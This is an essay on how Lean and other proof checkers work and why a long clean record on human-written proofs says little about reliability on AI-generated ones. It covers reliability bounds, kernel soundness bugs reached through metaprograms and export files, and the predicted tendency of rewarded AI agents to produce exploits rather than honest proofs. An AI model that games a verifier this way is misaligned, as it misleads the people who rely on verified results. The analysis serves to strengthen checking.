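# Human-written and machine-searched proofs as different inputs to proof checkers

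## How a proof checker works and what it is given to check

A formal proof is a mathematical argument written in a fixed logical language, in steps small enough for a computer to test each one against the rules. A proof checker is a program that reads a formal proof and accepts or rejects it. Most people use one as part of a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to check proofs of the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and engineers use them to prove that software does what it should.

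For decades people wrote nearly all of these proofs, and the work was slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had produced in 11 days. An AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the rush to check it.

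Lean might receive a lemma that a mathematician has typed, such as 0 + n = n for every natural number n, with a two-line proof by induction. It might also receive a declaration of a new data type, put together by a program, with a slot that has no effect on the type's contents and holds an expression that breaks the typing rules. Nobody would write such a declaration by hand, because it has no mathematical use, and Lean would stop anyone who typed it in the usual way. But a program can pass it straight to the checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a declaration of this kind got a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture past Lean in July 2026. Lean has handled hundreds of thousands of ordinary lemmas, but that record may be weak evidence of how well it handles declarations like this one.

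### From source text to verdict

In Lean, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 fits on one line:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The statement stands between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

Lean parses the line into a syntax tree and passes the tree to the elaborator, the front end that turns what a user writes into complete terms of Lean's core language. There is plenty to fill in. The line leaves open whether 2 is a natural number, an integer or a real, and which operation `+` stands for. With nothing to suggest otherwise, the elaborator settles on the natural numbers (`Nat`), looks up the addition that the library has registered for them, and produces this statement:

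```lean
@Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 4 (instOfNatNat 4))
```

The proof expands in the same way, from `rfl` to `@rfl Nat (2 + 2)`, with 2 + 2 again in its long form. This complete expression is the proof term. Longer proofs use tactics, commands such as `simp` that run a program to look for a proof, but a tactic that succeeds also produces a proof term.

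The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that must be correct for anyone to trust the assistant's results. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by type-checking it, much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a number does return one. For example, suppose a user states that 2 + 2 = 4 and the proof term is `rfl` applied to 2 + 2. That term proves 2 + 2 = 2 + 2, which differs as text from the user's statement, so the kernel uses computation to check whether the two agree. It unfolds `+` to the basic definition of addition, evaluates both sides to 4, and accepts the proof.

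Lean then adds the theorem to its environment, the table of everything it has accepted so far, and later proofs can cite it by name. If a program had paired the same proof term with the statement 2 + 2 = 5, the kernel would have compared 4 with 5 and rejected the pair.

### What the kernel has to do

The kernel reads a small language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a proof checker, lists ten kinds of expression, including variables, function applications and literal numbers. For every declaration, the kernel checks that the name is new, that the stated type is a type, and that it contains no unbound variables. An axiom has to pass only these checks, so careful readers ask Lean to print the axioms a theorem depends on and look for any beyond the three standard ones. A theorem must also pass the comparison described above between the type of its proof term and its statement.

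Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether two terms are equal. The kernel treats them as equal if they agree after it unfolds definitions, applies functions to their arguments and runs recursions on data. Lean adds further rules, one of which makes any two proofs of the same statement equal. *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's official reference manual, states that the kernel's equality is not always transitive and that some terms make the type checker run forever. It adds that neither defect affects soundness, and that the only endless runs known so far came from code written to cause them.

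Arithmetic needs a shortcut. Lean defines a natural number as either zero or the successor of another natural number:

```lean
inductive Nat
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

By definition, a million is a million nested successors, and no checker could multiply large numbers in that form. The kernel therefore stores numbers as ordinary big integers and has built-in routines for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, remainders, powers and comparisons. Each routine must give the same answer as the definition, including in corner cases (in Lean, 3 − 5 and 3 / 0 are both 0). If a routine and the definition disagreed, the kernel could compute two different values for the same term, and a contradiction would be easy to derive.

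An inductive type, such as `Nat`, is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its members, called constructors. Users can declare new inductive types, and the kernel must accept or reject each one. For each type it accepts, the kernel derives a recursor, the rule that allows proof by induction and definition by recursion on that type.

The kernel must reject some type declarations because they would make the logic inconsistent. Suppose it admitted a type `Bad` with a single constructor `mk`, which takes a function from `Bad` to `False`, the statement that should have no proof. Define a function f by the rule f(mk g) = g(mk g). Then f takes any member of `Bad` to a proof of `False`, so mk f is a member of `Bad`, and f(mk f) is a proof of `False`. The kernel therefore rejects any constructor with an argument whose type contains the new type to the left of a function arrow.

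A nested inductive type is one in which the type under definition appears inside another type. The usual example is a tree whose node holds a list of trees:

```lean
inductive Tree
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Here the kernel cannot just look at the constructors of `Tree`, because more trees sit inside `List`. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how the kernel makes a temporary copy of `List` that can hold only trees, checks `Tree` and the copy together as a pair of types that refer to each other, and then translates the result back into terms of the ordinary `List`. If the container is built on another container, as Lean's arrays are built on lists, the kernel has to copy that one too. This adds a lot of machinery to a component valued for being small. In the Zulip Chat Archive, which records the Lean community's discussions, one contributor hoped to move the construction out of the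 kernel and leave only a check of its result.

### Three ways in

The line about 2 + 2 arrived as ordinary source: somebody wrote text, and the elaborator built the term.

A metaprogram, which is code that runs inside the proof assistant and can build terms and declarations, offers another route to the kernel. *Metaprogramming in Lean 4* places metaprograms at the level where Lean parses and elaborates, rather than the level where users state theorems. Tactics are metaprograms, and they are mostly harmless. But a metaprogram can also construct a declaration and call the function `Lean.addDecl`, which hands it to the kernel without the elaborator's usual checks. People who test checkers do this deliberately. *Negative lean kernel tests* (Hill, 2025) contains a request for Lean files that call `addDecl` with declarations the kernel ought to reject.

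A metaprogram can also add a theorem to the environment without calling the kernel. This flaw is in the software around the kernel and does not affect whether the kernel itself is correct. Replaying the stored declarations through the kernel afterwards detects the bypass.

Hill also asked for invalid export files. Export files are the remaining way to give a proof to a checker. The tool lean4export writes declarations to a file in the kernel's own language, and any program can then read and check the file without running the rest of Lean. Independent checkers for the same logic, maintained by other people, work from these files. Two of the main ones are nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean itself (*Lean4Lean*, 2024). Since version 4.35.0, the single command `lake check` exports a development and rechecks it, and its stricter mode runs four additional kernels,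 according to de Moura (*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026).

An exported file leaves more room for strange input than a metaprogram does. When a metaprogram declares an inductive type, the kernel derives the recursor. An exported file lists the recursor as a separate entry, with counts and flags, and whoever writes the file can put false values there. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for checkers, has 97 invalid inputs that a correct checker must reject, with names such as `orphan-ctor`, `nat-rec-k-lie` and `nested-name-capture`. Nearly all of them test something that no mathematician has a reason to write. The bench also includes a 5.9-gigabyte export of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, which is far larger than all the invalid files together.

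*Comparator*, a Lean tool for judging proofs from strangers, combines these routes. According to its documentation, the judge writes a challenge file that contains the statement and a placeholder for the proof, and the other party supplies a solution file with the same statement and a real proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution cannot tamper with the judge's machine, and exports the results. It then checks that the two statements and every definition they use match and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and it replays the solution through the kernel. Lean's reference manual recommends Comparator for any proof that may be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

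Exporting removes the metaprogram but keeps the declarations it made, so Lean's release notes distinguish two kinds of kernel bug. Some can be exploited only by a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel. Others can still be exploited after export, so they also affect Comparator unless an independent checker runs too.

### An untrusted filter

Lean is designed so that nobody has to trust the elaborator. The elaborator is a large program that users can extend, and it certainly has bugs, so the kernel exists to catch the errors they cause. Under this principle, called the de Bruijn criterion, a reader needs to rely only on the small program that checks a proof, however complicated the search for that proof was. The kernel does catch such errors in everyday use. In *Getting `(kernel) application type mismatch` in theorems* (aron, 2025), a newcomer could not understand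 an error in two theorems. The word "kernel" in the message meant that the elaborator had let through a term that the kernel then rejected.

Yet the elaborator also limits what reaches the kernel. It does its own type-checking, which stops most ill-formed terms, and it puts the rest into standard forms. For example, a user may define a function by recursion in whatever way is convenient, but the kernel's language has no recursive definitions of that kind, so the elaborator translates each one into recursors or a few other fixed patterns. As a result, the kernel receives terms with similar structure from thousands of authors with different habits.

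In the July 2026 bug, the kernel failed to check an argument in one position of a nested inductive type. De Moura writes that the front end did check it, so the bad declaration could reach the kernel only through a metaprogram. As long as declarations came through the front end, its check hid the bug in the trusted kernel, even though the front end itself is untrusted.

This was a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something that does not follow. A checker that wrongly rejects a good proof is a nuisance, and a correct proof of a badly worded statement is a different problem, which no kernel can detect. The standard way to demonstrate a soundness bug is to get the checker to accept a proof of `False`, a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts one can be led to accept anything. According to the notes to version 4.32.2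 of Lean (2026), which fixed the July bug, a malicious metaprogram could obtain `False` "or any other theorem".

### Rocq and the HOL family

Proof assistants differ in what their kernels check. van Doorn (2024), in *The internals of Lean*, groups Rocq with Lean because both use dependent type theory, in which a type can depend on values (for instance, the type of lists of length n). Like Lean's kernel, Rocq's type-checks proof terms and admits inductive types. But it accepts recursive functions directly, so it must also check that they terminate. Lean's kernel doesn't need this check because the elaborator translates recursive functions before they reach it.

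HOL Light and Isabelle use simple type theory, in which types cannot mention values. In HOL Light, a theorem is a value that only the kernel's functions can create. These functions are ten basic rules of inference and a few others for adding definitions and axioms. HOL Light does not normally build a proof term for later checking. Untrusted code constructs inductive types, including nested ones, from existing types, so the kernel has no procedure for nested types that could contain a bug. But every HOL Light proof is a program that calls the kernel, so there is almost no distinction between ordinary source and metaprograms, a distinction that matters a lot in Lean.

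### Input distribution

The input distribution of a source of proofs is how often each kind of input reaches the checker from that source. One checker can serve several sources at once. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that volunteers settled all 22,028,942 implications between 4,694 simple algebraic laws. People wrote some of the proofs and automated provers generated others, and Lean checked them all.

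The chance that a checker wrongly accepts a submission depends on the submission's source as well as on the checker. With the same kernel, mathematicians typing lemmas may almost never trigger a particular fault, while a program assembling declarations may be much more likely to trigger it.

The thesis is that a long record of human use is good evidence about P_human(B) but weak evidence about P_machine(B). People's tools, libraries and habits have limited them to a small part of the inputs a checker can receive. Automated provers and AI agents can submit inputs outside that part, and an agent searching for a fault in the checker has a reason to do so.

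The main reply is that if a kernel bug can be reached only through a metaprogram or a doctored file, no proof in ordinary source has ever depended on it, so its discovery doesn't make the human-written libraries any less sound. The same holds for a machine's proof that arrives as ordinary source without its own metaprograms.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, argues that Lean code provides real evidence, but that when an AI has written it, somebody has to run further tests before relying on it. The post discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. People already read the phrase "checked in Lean" in two opposite ways, and the post rejects both. Some readers might call every paper with Lean code certainly correct. Others might say the check means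 little, because Lean has had a soundness bug and may have more, and AI systems will exploit whatever earns them a reward.

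## What years without a reported bug can prove when the source of proofs changes

A kernel always gives the same verdict on the same declaration, but it can still have a failure rate. Butler and Finelli explain why for flight-control programs at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They argue that a program is either correct or incorrect, but its surroundings feed it inputs in an order nobody can predict, so its failures are unpredictable too. A failure rate therefore describes a program together with a source of inputs.

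Reliability engineers call that source's pattern of use the operational profile. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines it as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, so it is another name for the input distribution. Testers who choose test cases in proportion to the profile can draw conclusions about later use with a stated level of confidence. Without that, Musa and Ackerman think system testing is mostly guesswork. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) also recommends dividing development effort according to expected use. This makes sense while the users stay the same, but it means that rarely used features get the least attention.

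### Regions and failure rates

Divide everything a checker can receive into regions, so that each input falls into exactly one. One region might hold equations between natural numbers, and another might hold nested inductive types with an unused parameter. Let p_i be the share of human-written inputs that fall into region i, and q_i the share of machine-made inputs. Let b_i be the chance that an input from region i makes the checker accept something it should reject. If B stands for such a wrongful acceptance, the two failure rates are:

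```text
P_human(B)   = p_1 b_1 + p_2 b_2 + p_3 b_3 + ...
P_machine(B) = q_1 b_1 + q_2 b_2 + q_3 b_3 + ...
```

The b_i are the same in both lines because the checker is the same program. Suppose its only fault is triggered by half of the inputs in one region. If one human input in 10 million and one machine input in 1,000 fall in that region, the fault is triggered by one human input in 20 million and one machine input in 2,000.

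Using the same b_i for both sources requires care, because people and machines may pick different inputs within a region. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, acknowledges a similar weakness in a method that counts how often each piece of a program runs. If the values that cause failure become more common, failures can rise even though the count stays the same.

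Lean's July 2026 bug is a good example. People declare nested inductive types often enough that a region containing all of them would have looked well tested. The bug involved only the few that had an ill-typed expression in an unused slot. Only a finer division would have separated these from the rest, and nobody had a particular reason to make that division before the bug was found.

### The bound from a clean record

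Suppose a checker has handled n independent human-written inputs without a failure. If its failure rate on such inputs is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the r that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95 percent probability. For large n, this bound is approximately ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

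With 300,000 clean proofs, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Nuclear engineers use the same calculation. They tested the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*).

One in 100,000 is a modest guarantee for a kernel, since it allows ten wrongful acceptances in the next million proofs, even if the same people go on writing the same kind of mathematics. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees a period without failures should give even odds that the next failure-free period will last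 at least as long. By their formula, after 300,000 proofs without a failure, the chance of checking another million without one is 300,000/1,300,000, or 23 percent.

Almost everyone starts with some opinion of a small kernel that experts wrote with soundness in mind. Littlewood and Strigini allow for this, but point out that the confidence then comes mostly from that prior opinion. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to be able to expect a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in the million hours from the start. That belief may be reasonable, but it needs separate support, because the clean record provides very little.

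Butler and Finelli calculate how much testing would be needed without such beliefs. For a flight system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years on one test machine and 114 years on 10,000 of them. They grant that testing is feasible when inputs arrive slowly in use but can be run quickly in tests. Proof checkers seem to meet this condition, since a computer can check a lemma much faster than a person can write one, but there are too few new inputs to run.

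### Carrying the bound over to machines

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could use tests of a program in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Bishop and Povyakalo later found a way to make that prediction when the inputs fall into known classes and the testers have counted the tests in each.

Write n_i for the number of clean tests in region i. At 95 percent confidence, and with a slight approximation on the cautious side, the clean record is compatible with any set of b_i for which the sum of n_i b_i is at most 3. It helps to think of the 3 as a budget. Someone who wants the machine failure rate to be as high as the record permits should spend the budget where it buys the most, in the region with the largest q_i/n_i. If that region can absorb the whole budget, its b_i is 3/n_i. Since n_i is n times p_i, the bound on the machine rate comes to:

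```text
P_machine(B) ≤ (3/n) × (the largest value of q_i/p_i)
```

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests in five classes, with only six tests in the rarest class. While use matches the tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. They then increase the rarest class from 0.2 percent of demands to 10.2 percent and reduce the most common class by the same amount. The ratio for the rarest class is 51, and their exact calculation puts the new bound at 4 in 100, about 40 times the old one. Another way to read the ratio is that most of the old tests are irrelevant to the new use, so 3,000 tests count as about 59.

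If people have never entered a region, p_i is zero and the ratio is undefined. The record is then consistent with a b_i of 1, where the checker wrongly accepts every input of that kind. The only remaining limit on failures from the region is q_i, because a region cannot produce more failures than it has visits.

Take a checker with 300,000 clean human proofs behind it, and a region that one human proof in 10 million enters. The expected number of human visits is 0.03, so there is a 97 percent chance that nobody has ever been there. Now give the checker a million machine proofs, one in 1,000 of which enters the region. That makes 1,000 visits. If the region has a fault that every visit triggers, Lean or any other checker in this position would accept 1,000 bad proofs, after a human record that was very probably spotless. (The shares are invented for the example. Real ones would have to come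 from measurement.)

The ratio here is 10,000, and multiplying it by 1 in 100,000 gives a bound of 10 percent. This formula overstates the danger because only 0.1 percent of machine proofs enter the region, too few to produce that many failures. Of a million such proofs, at most 1,000 can fail there, plus about ten elsewhere. The clean record is therefore compatible with about 1,010 wrongful acceptances in a million machine proofs, compared with ten in a million human ones.

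Targeted testing is a quick remedy, provided somebody knows that the region exists. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 300 extra clean tests in the rarest class cut the 40-fold increase to a little over twofold. In the checker example, 300 clean tests drawn from the region in the way machines draw from it would bring the machine bound back to 1 in 100,000. People would have to write three billion proofs to reach the region 300 times. The invalid inputs in the Lean Kernel Arena provide some targeted testing, but each was chosen to probe a particular weak point, so they are not a random sample.

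### Why a library is a poor sample

The 3/n bound depends on conditions that Bishop and Povyakalo take from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Test inputs must follow the same distribution as inputs in use, the runs must be independent, any failure must be detectable, and no failures may occur. A reactor protection system nearly meets these conditions. It normally resets after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state, and if it fails to shut the reactor down in a simulated emergency, the failure is easy to spot.

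The proofs in a formal library are far from independent trials. One author may prove forty lemmas about a new definition by adapting a single argument, and the same few tactics build the proof terms for thousands of others. The kernel checks such proofs in nearly the same way. Suppose 300,000 proofs fall into groups of 100, and every proof in a group exercises the kernel identically. The record then contains only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The 22 million implications of the Equational Theories Project all concern simple laws for a single operation, so they shouldn't be counted as 22 million independent trials.

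Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include an assessor's doubts about whether tests are independent in the calculation and derive conservative bounds for systems that have shown no failures. Someone still has to specify how strong those doubts are, and for Lean libraries that would take a study of how similar proofs are as inputs to the kernel.

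The detection condition is also doubtful, because mathematicians mostly state true lemmas, and a wrongly accepted proof of a true lemma looks like any other success. The formula assumes that no failures occurred, but we know only that none were reported.

Rechecking the library adds almost nothing to n. If a community runs the same kernel over the same 300,000 proofs every night for three years, it will accumulate more than 300 million clean runs. Putting that number into the formula would give a bound of about 1 in 100 million, but the bound would be meaningless because each rerun repeats a trial whose result is already known. A rerun can reveal at most a hardware error or a damaged file.

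Rechecking a library is more useful after somebody changes the kernel, because it shows whether the change broke anything that the library uses. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in it seems to be a long run without failures. Bishop and Povyakalo likewise say that engineers who correct a protection system must test it again from scratch. Because kernels change, a kernel's "years of use" belong to a series of slightly different programs, and the latest may be a few weeks old.

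### Which faults survive long use

Developers find and fix the frequent faults early, so the faults that remain in an old program are mostly those its users rarely trigger. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time.

Bishop calculates the greatest risk a surviving fault can pose. Suppose a fault causes failure with probability r on each run, and developers remove it as soon as it shows. The probability that it causes no failure in T runs and then causes one on the next is r(1 − r)^T. This is low when r is large, because the fault would probably have shown earlier, and low when r is small, because the fault rarely causes failure. It peaks at r = 1/(T + 1), where it is just under 1/(2.718 T). After 300,000 runs, a single fault can therefore add at most about 1 in 815,000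 to the probability of failure on the next run, whatever its value of r, and N faults can add at most N times that.

This is reassuring for people who keep using the program as before, but r is the rate at which they trigger the fault, and other people's rate may be quite different. Bishop's method multiplies each fault's share of the bound by the change in how often the faulty code runs. In a small example, a program has two branches of equal length, and 99 percent of the tests follow one of them. If later use splits evenly between the branches, the bound for the whole program rises 17-fold. If the tests had split evenly and later use had been uneven, the bound would not have changed. Bishop calls the even split a "fair" test profile, and concedes that loops, subroutines and linked decisions usually make a perfectly fair profile unachievable.

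The same paper gives a possible real case, a commercial teleswitch (a remotely controlled switch) whose field record shows a sudden drop in reliability after about a tenth of a year of use. Bishop suggests that the move from field trials to full operation may have caused the drop. This is the pattern to expect when a product leaves the people who tested it.

A developer could instrument a proof checker's kernel to count how often each piece of code runs, then compare the counts for Mathlib with those for a batch of AI proofs. Code that runs constantly for the AI proofs but hardly ever for Mathlib would be an obvious place to test. But this method assumes that each fault is in a particular piece of code, and the July bug was a missing check. A check that nobody wrote has no count, and the code around it may have run many thousands of times on harmless types.

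### What an accepted proof is worth after a long search

Developers can use a checker's failure rate to see how often it goes wrong. Someone looking at an accepted proof needs to know how likely it is that the checker accepted it because of a fault, which depends partly on the number of attempts and the difficulty of the statement.

Suppose a program repeatedly tries to prove a statement. Each attempt has a chance h of producing an honest proof and a chance e of producing an exploit, an input that the checker accepts only because of a fault. The checker rejects everything else, so exploits make up a share e/(e + h) of the accepted inputs. The table compares different statements with e fixed at one in a million.

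| Statement | Honest proof per attempt (h) | Chance that an accepted proof is an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Routine lemma | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Very hard theorem | 1 in 100 million | about 99 percent |
| False statement | 0 | 100 percent |

The kernel, its faults and the search program are the same in every row. For the routine lemma, the search finds a genuine proof after about 100 attempts and stops long before an exploit is likely. For the very hard theorem, an exploit takes about a million attempts on average and a genuine proof takes 100 million, so the search usually finds an exploit first. This can happen even if the program isn't designed to target exploits, because the checker discards every failed attempt and keeps any that passes, genuine or not.

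If the logic is consistent, a false statement has no honest proof, so any accepted proof of it is an exploit. A smaller e only increases the number of attempts an exploit is likely to take. The chance of at least one exploit in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − e)^K, which Butler and Finelli also use for the chance that a system fails at least once in a run of inputs. If e is one in a million, a mathematician who gives up after a hundred attempts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an exploit. A million attempts give a 63 percent chance, and three million give 95 percent.

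These figures assume that each attempt is independent of the others. A program that repeats one failed trick a million times has effectively made one attempt, while a program that learns from the checker's error messages may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture belongs near the bottom row, since most mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes de Moura's account. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance, on July 25, 2026. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Even before anyone found the fault, a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted a disproof of Collatz had good reason to suspect the kernel. The episode doesn't give a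 value for e, however, because calculating a rate from this one success would also require the number of attempts.

A proof can be suspiciously short even when the theorem is true. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a very short "proof" of the theorem because of a bug that affected every stable version up to that one. Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but a valid formal proof that short almost certainly doesn't exist, so this one deserves as much suspicion as a proof of a false statement.

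Nobody has measured e for ordinary proof search, and one in a million may be far too high. If a program writes only ordinary source and never builds odd declarations, e might be one in a trillion. The accepted proof of the very hard theorem would then be an exploit only about one time in 10,000. The result in that row depends on how e compares with h, so a small e isn't reassuring until we know how hard the theorem is. Adding a second checker lowers e only to the extent that no single input defeats both. According to Lean's notes on the July bug, Kumar had combined it with a separate bug in nanoda, which has since been fixed.

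Training could also increase e. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that if AI agents are rewarded for getting past a faulty formal tool, they will learn to exploit its faults. It bases this prediction on the way agents have exploited other tests. This might happen quickly. On statements as hard as the one in the middle row of the table, 99 out of 100 rewards would go to exploits, and the next version of the agent would produce more of them.

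### When future use is of the same kind

A natural reply is that past use is good evidence about future use of the same kind, and that much AI-written Lean is of the same kind because models learn from human libraries, write ordinary source and send it through the same elaborator. The formula is consistent with the first claim. If q_i equals p_i in every region, the largest ratio is 1 and the human bound carries over unchanged. If no region becomes more than twice as common, the bound at most doubles.

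The reply is stronger in a restricted setting. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) study how safe operation so far can support confidence in autonomous vehicles. They remark that a vehicle with a limited task in a protected place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, is easier to assess than one with a more varied job. An AI prover that may submit only ordinary source, without metaprograms of its own, is in a similar position, so the human record is good evidence in its case.

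It is hard to establish that two sources produce the same kind of proof. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity between products, and the same is true of sources of proofs. Overall resemblance is not enough. In the worked example, 99.9 percent of the machine's proofs could have come from the same distribution as the human ones, yet the bound on the failure rate still rose from 10 in a million to 1,010 in a million. The whole increase came from one region, and a reader who sampled a hundred of the machine's proofs would probably have seen none from it.

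The bound of 1,010 is a worst case, not a forecast. If the region has no fault, its b_i is zero and the machine's visits to it do no harm. A weak guarantee about machine proofs is therefore not evidence that the kernel is unsound on them.

The reply also holds only if the amount of future use is roughly the same. A clean record on 300,000 proofs is fair evidence that a checker will be reliable on the next 300,000 of the same kind, but much weaker evidence for the next 300 million. AI increases the volume of proofs even where it doesn't change their style. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 26 times as many lines as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

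Machines can build up their own record, and this seems the better way to assess them. A million independent machine proofs without a wrongful acceptance would give a bound of 3 in a million without requiring an estimate of a ratio, although a new model or a new way of prompting it could change the distribution again. A tester can make failures visible by having the machine try to prove statements known to be false, so that every acceptance is a failure. Three million such attempts without an acceptance would put e below one in a million at 95 percent confidence, but that is far from enough for the very hard theorem in the table. Reducing the chance of an exploit to 1 percent for that theorem would require an e of about one in 10 billion, and so about 30 billion attempts without an acceptance.

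## What human-written libraries put through the checker

Mathlib is the largest body of human-written Lean code. Hales reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, adds that software generated many of the definitions and that 28 maintainers decide what gets in.

The kernel receives far more text than people write. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the exported Mathlib library is 112.1 million lines long, about 45 for every line of source, although the export also includes the parts of Lean's core library that Mathlib depends on. The official kernel checks the export in 34 minutes of processor time.

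Mathlib's declarations are a huge but far from random sample of what a kernel can receive. Lean's tools and Mathlib's rules both shape the sample, and both mostly favor well-formed declarations that resemble existing ones.

### What the tools let through

The elaborator kept Mathlib's authors from seeing the July 2026 bug and a related gap in the kernel's checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes this gap. When a user declares a type with a parameter, such as a tree with labels of type α, every mention of the tree within its own declaration must use that same α. The elaborator enforced this rule, but the kernel could miss violations where its own processing dropped the offending argument.

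Some bad terms do get past the elaborator. The same release notes mention that the tactics `lia` and `grind` sometimes produced proofs that the kernel rejected, because an integer expression had a different structure from the polynomial the tactic had worked with. Ordinary use therefore does some testing of whether the kernel rejects bad proofs. But faulty tactics mostly test the comparison between a proof and its statement, and hardly test the checks on new data types.

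Mathlib contributors declare types with a few standard commands, mainly `structure`, `class` and `inductive`. A structure is an inductive type with one constructor and named fields, and a class is a structure whose values Lean can usually find by itself. The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* give the example of `Module`, a class that extends an existing one and adds two laws. Since Mathlib builds its algebra this way, the kernel constantly extracts fields from one-constructor types and unfolds long chains of them. Nested types, and groups of types that refer to each other, probably come up much less often.

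Other commands generate whole theorems. An author who proves a fact about groups in multiplicative notation can tag it `@[to_additive]`, and Lean will produce the additive version too. The tags `@[simps]` and `@[reassoc]` also generate lemmas. These tags run metaprograms, so some of the Mathlib declarations that the kernel checks are generated by metaprograms, but they are much like those people write. The kernel also checks an additive copy in nearly the same steps as the original, so the copy adds little as a test.

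Limits on time and memory keep out long computations. Lean's `maxHeartbeats` option caps the work Lean may do on a declaration. Mathlib's style linters, which warn about departures from its conventions, require authors to confine any increase to a single command and explain it in a comment. Since version 4.33.0, another option has limited how deeply the kernel may recurse, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). Previously the limit depended on the computer's stack, so the same proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. Authors who hit such a limit usually have good reason to split the proof up, so Mathlib rarely takes the kernel near its limits.

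### What Mathlib's rules leave out

Mathlib's rules on normal forms affect the kernel's work. When there are several equivalent ways to state something, such as that a set is nonempty, contributors try to settle on one and use it throughout. The terms the kernel compares therefore often match already, so it relies less on the more complicated parts of its equality test. Many of the other style rules have no effect on the kernel. For example, contributors must write `fun` instead of `λ` and keep lines to 100 characters, but the elaborator produces the same term either way.

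Naming habits can also hide a bug. The kernel gives its temporary copy of a container for a nested type a name containing `_nested`. Until version 4.33.0, a user's declaration could contain the same marker and clash with that copy, which was a soundness bug. Mathlib's linter for odd names would miss such a name because it looks for double underscores. The clash didn't arise in Mathlib because nobody naming a lemma about groups or graphs would think of using `_nested`.

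Mathlib's documentation describes the style linters as having no bearing on correctness, but one of them warns about every option whose name starts with `debug`. One such option, `debug.skipKernelTC`, makes Lean skip the kernel's type check. A thread about it appears in a list of past discussions that Niels Voss contributed to *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025). *Lint Together* (Testa, 2025) points out that a linter looking only at finished declarations would have a hard time detecting which options an author had set. The warning therefore helps ensure that Mathlib's theorems go through the kernel.

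Mathlib also bans the tactic `native_decide`. To prove that a large number is prime, for example, an author can use `decide`, which has the kernel run a primality test step by step. With `native_decide`, Lean runs the test as ordinary code, and the kernel accepts the answer by means of an extra axiom. Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax* explains that the tactic is banned because it depends on the entire compiler being correct, and that at present it is probably possible to prove `False` with it. In *Linter for native_decide*, Rothgang (2025) noticed that Mathlib's automated tests weren't enforcing the ban and proposed a linter to do so. Because of the ban, Mathlib proofs very rarely rely on results from compiled code, and more of their computation runs inside the kernel.

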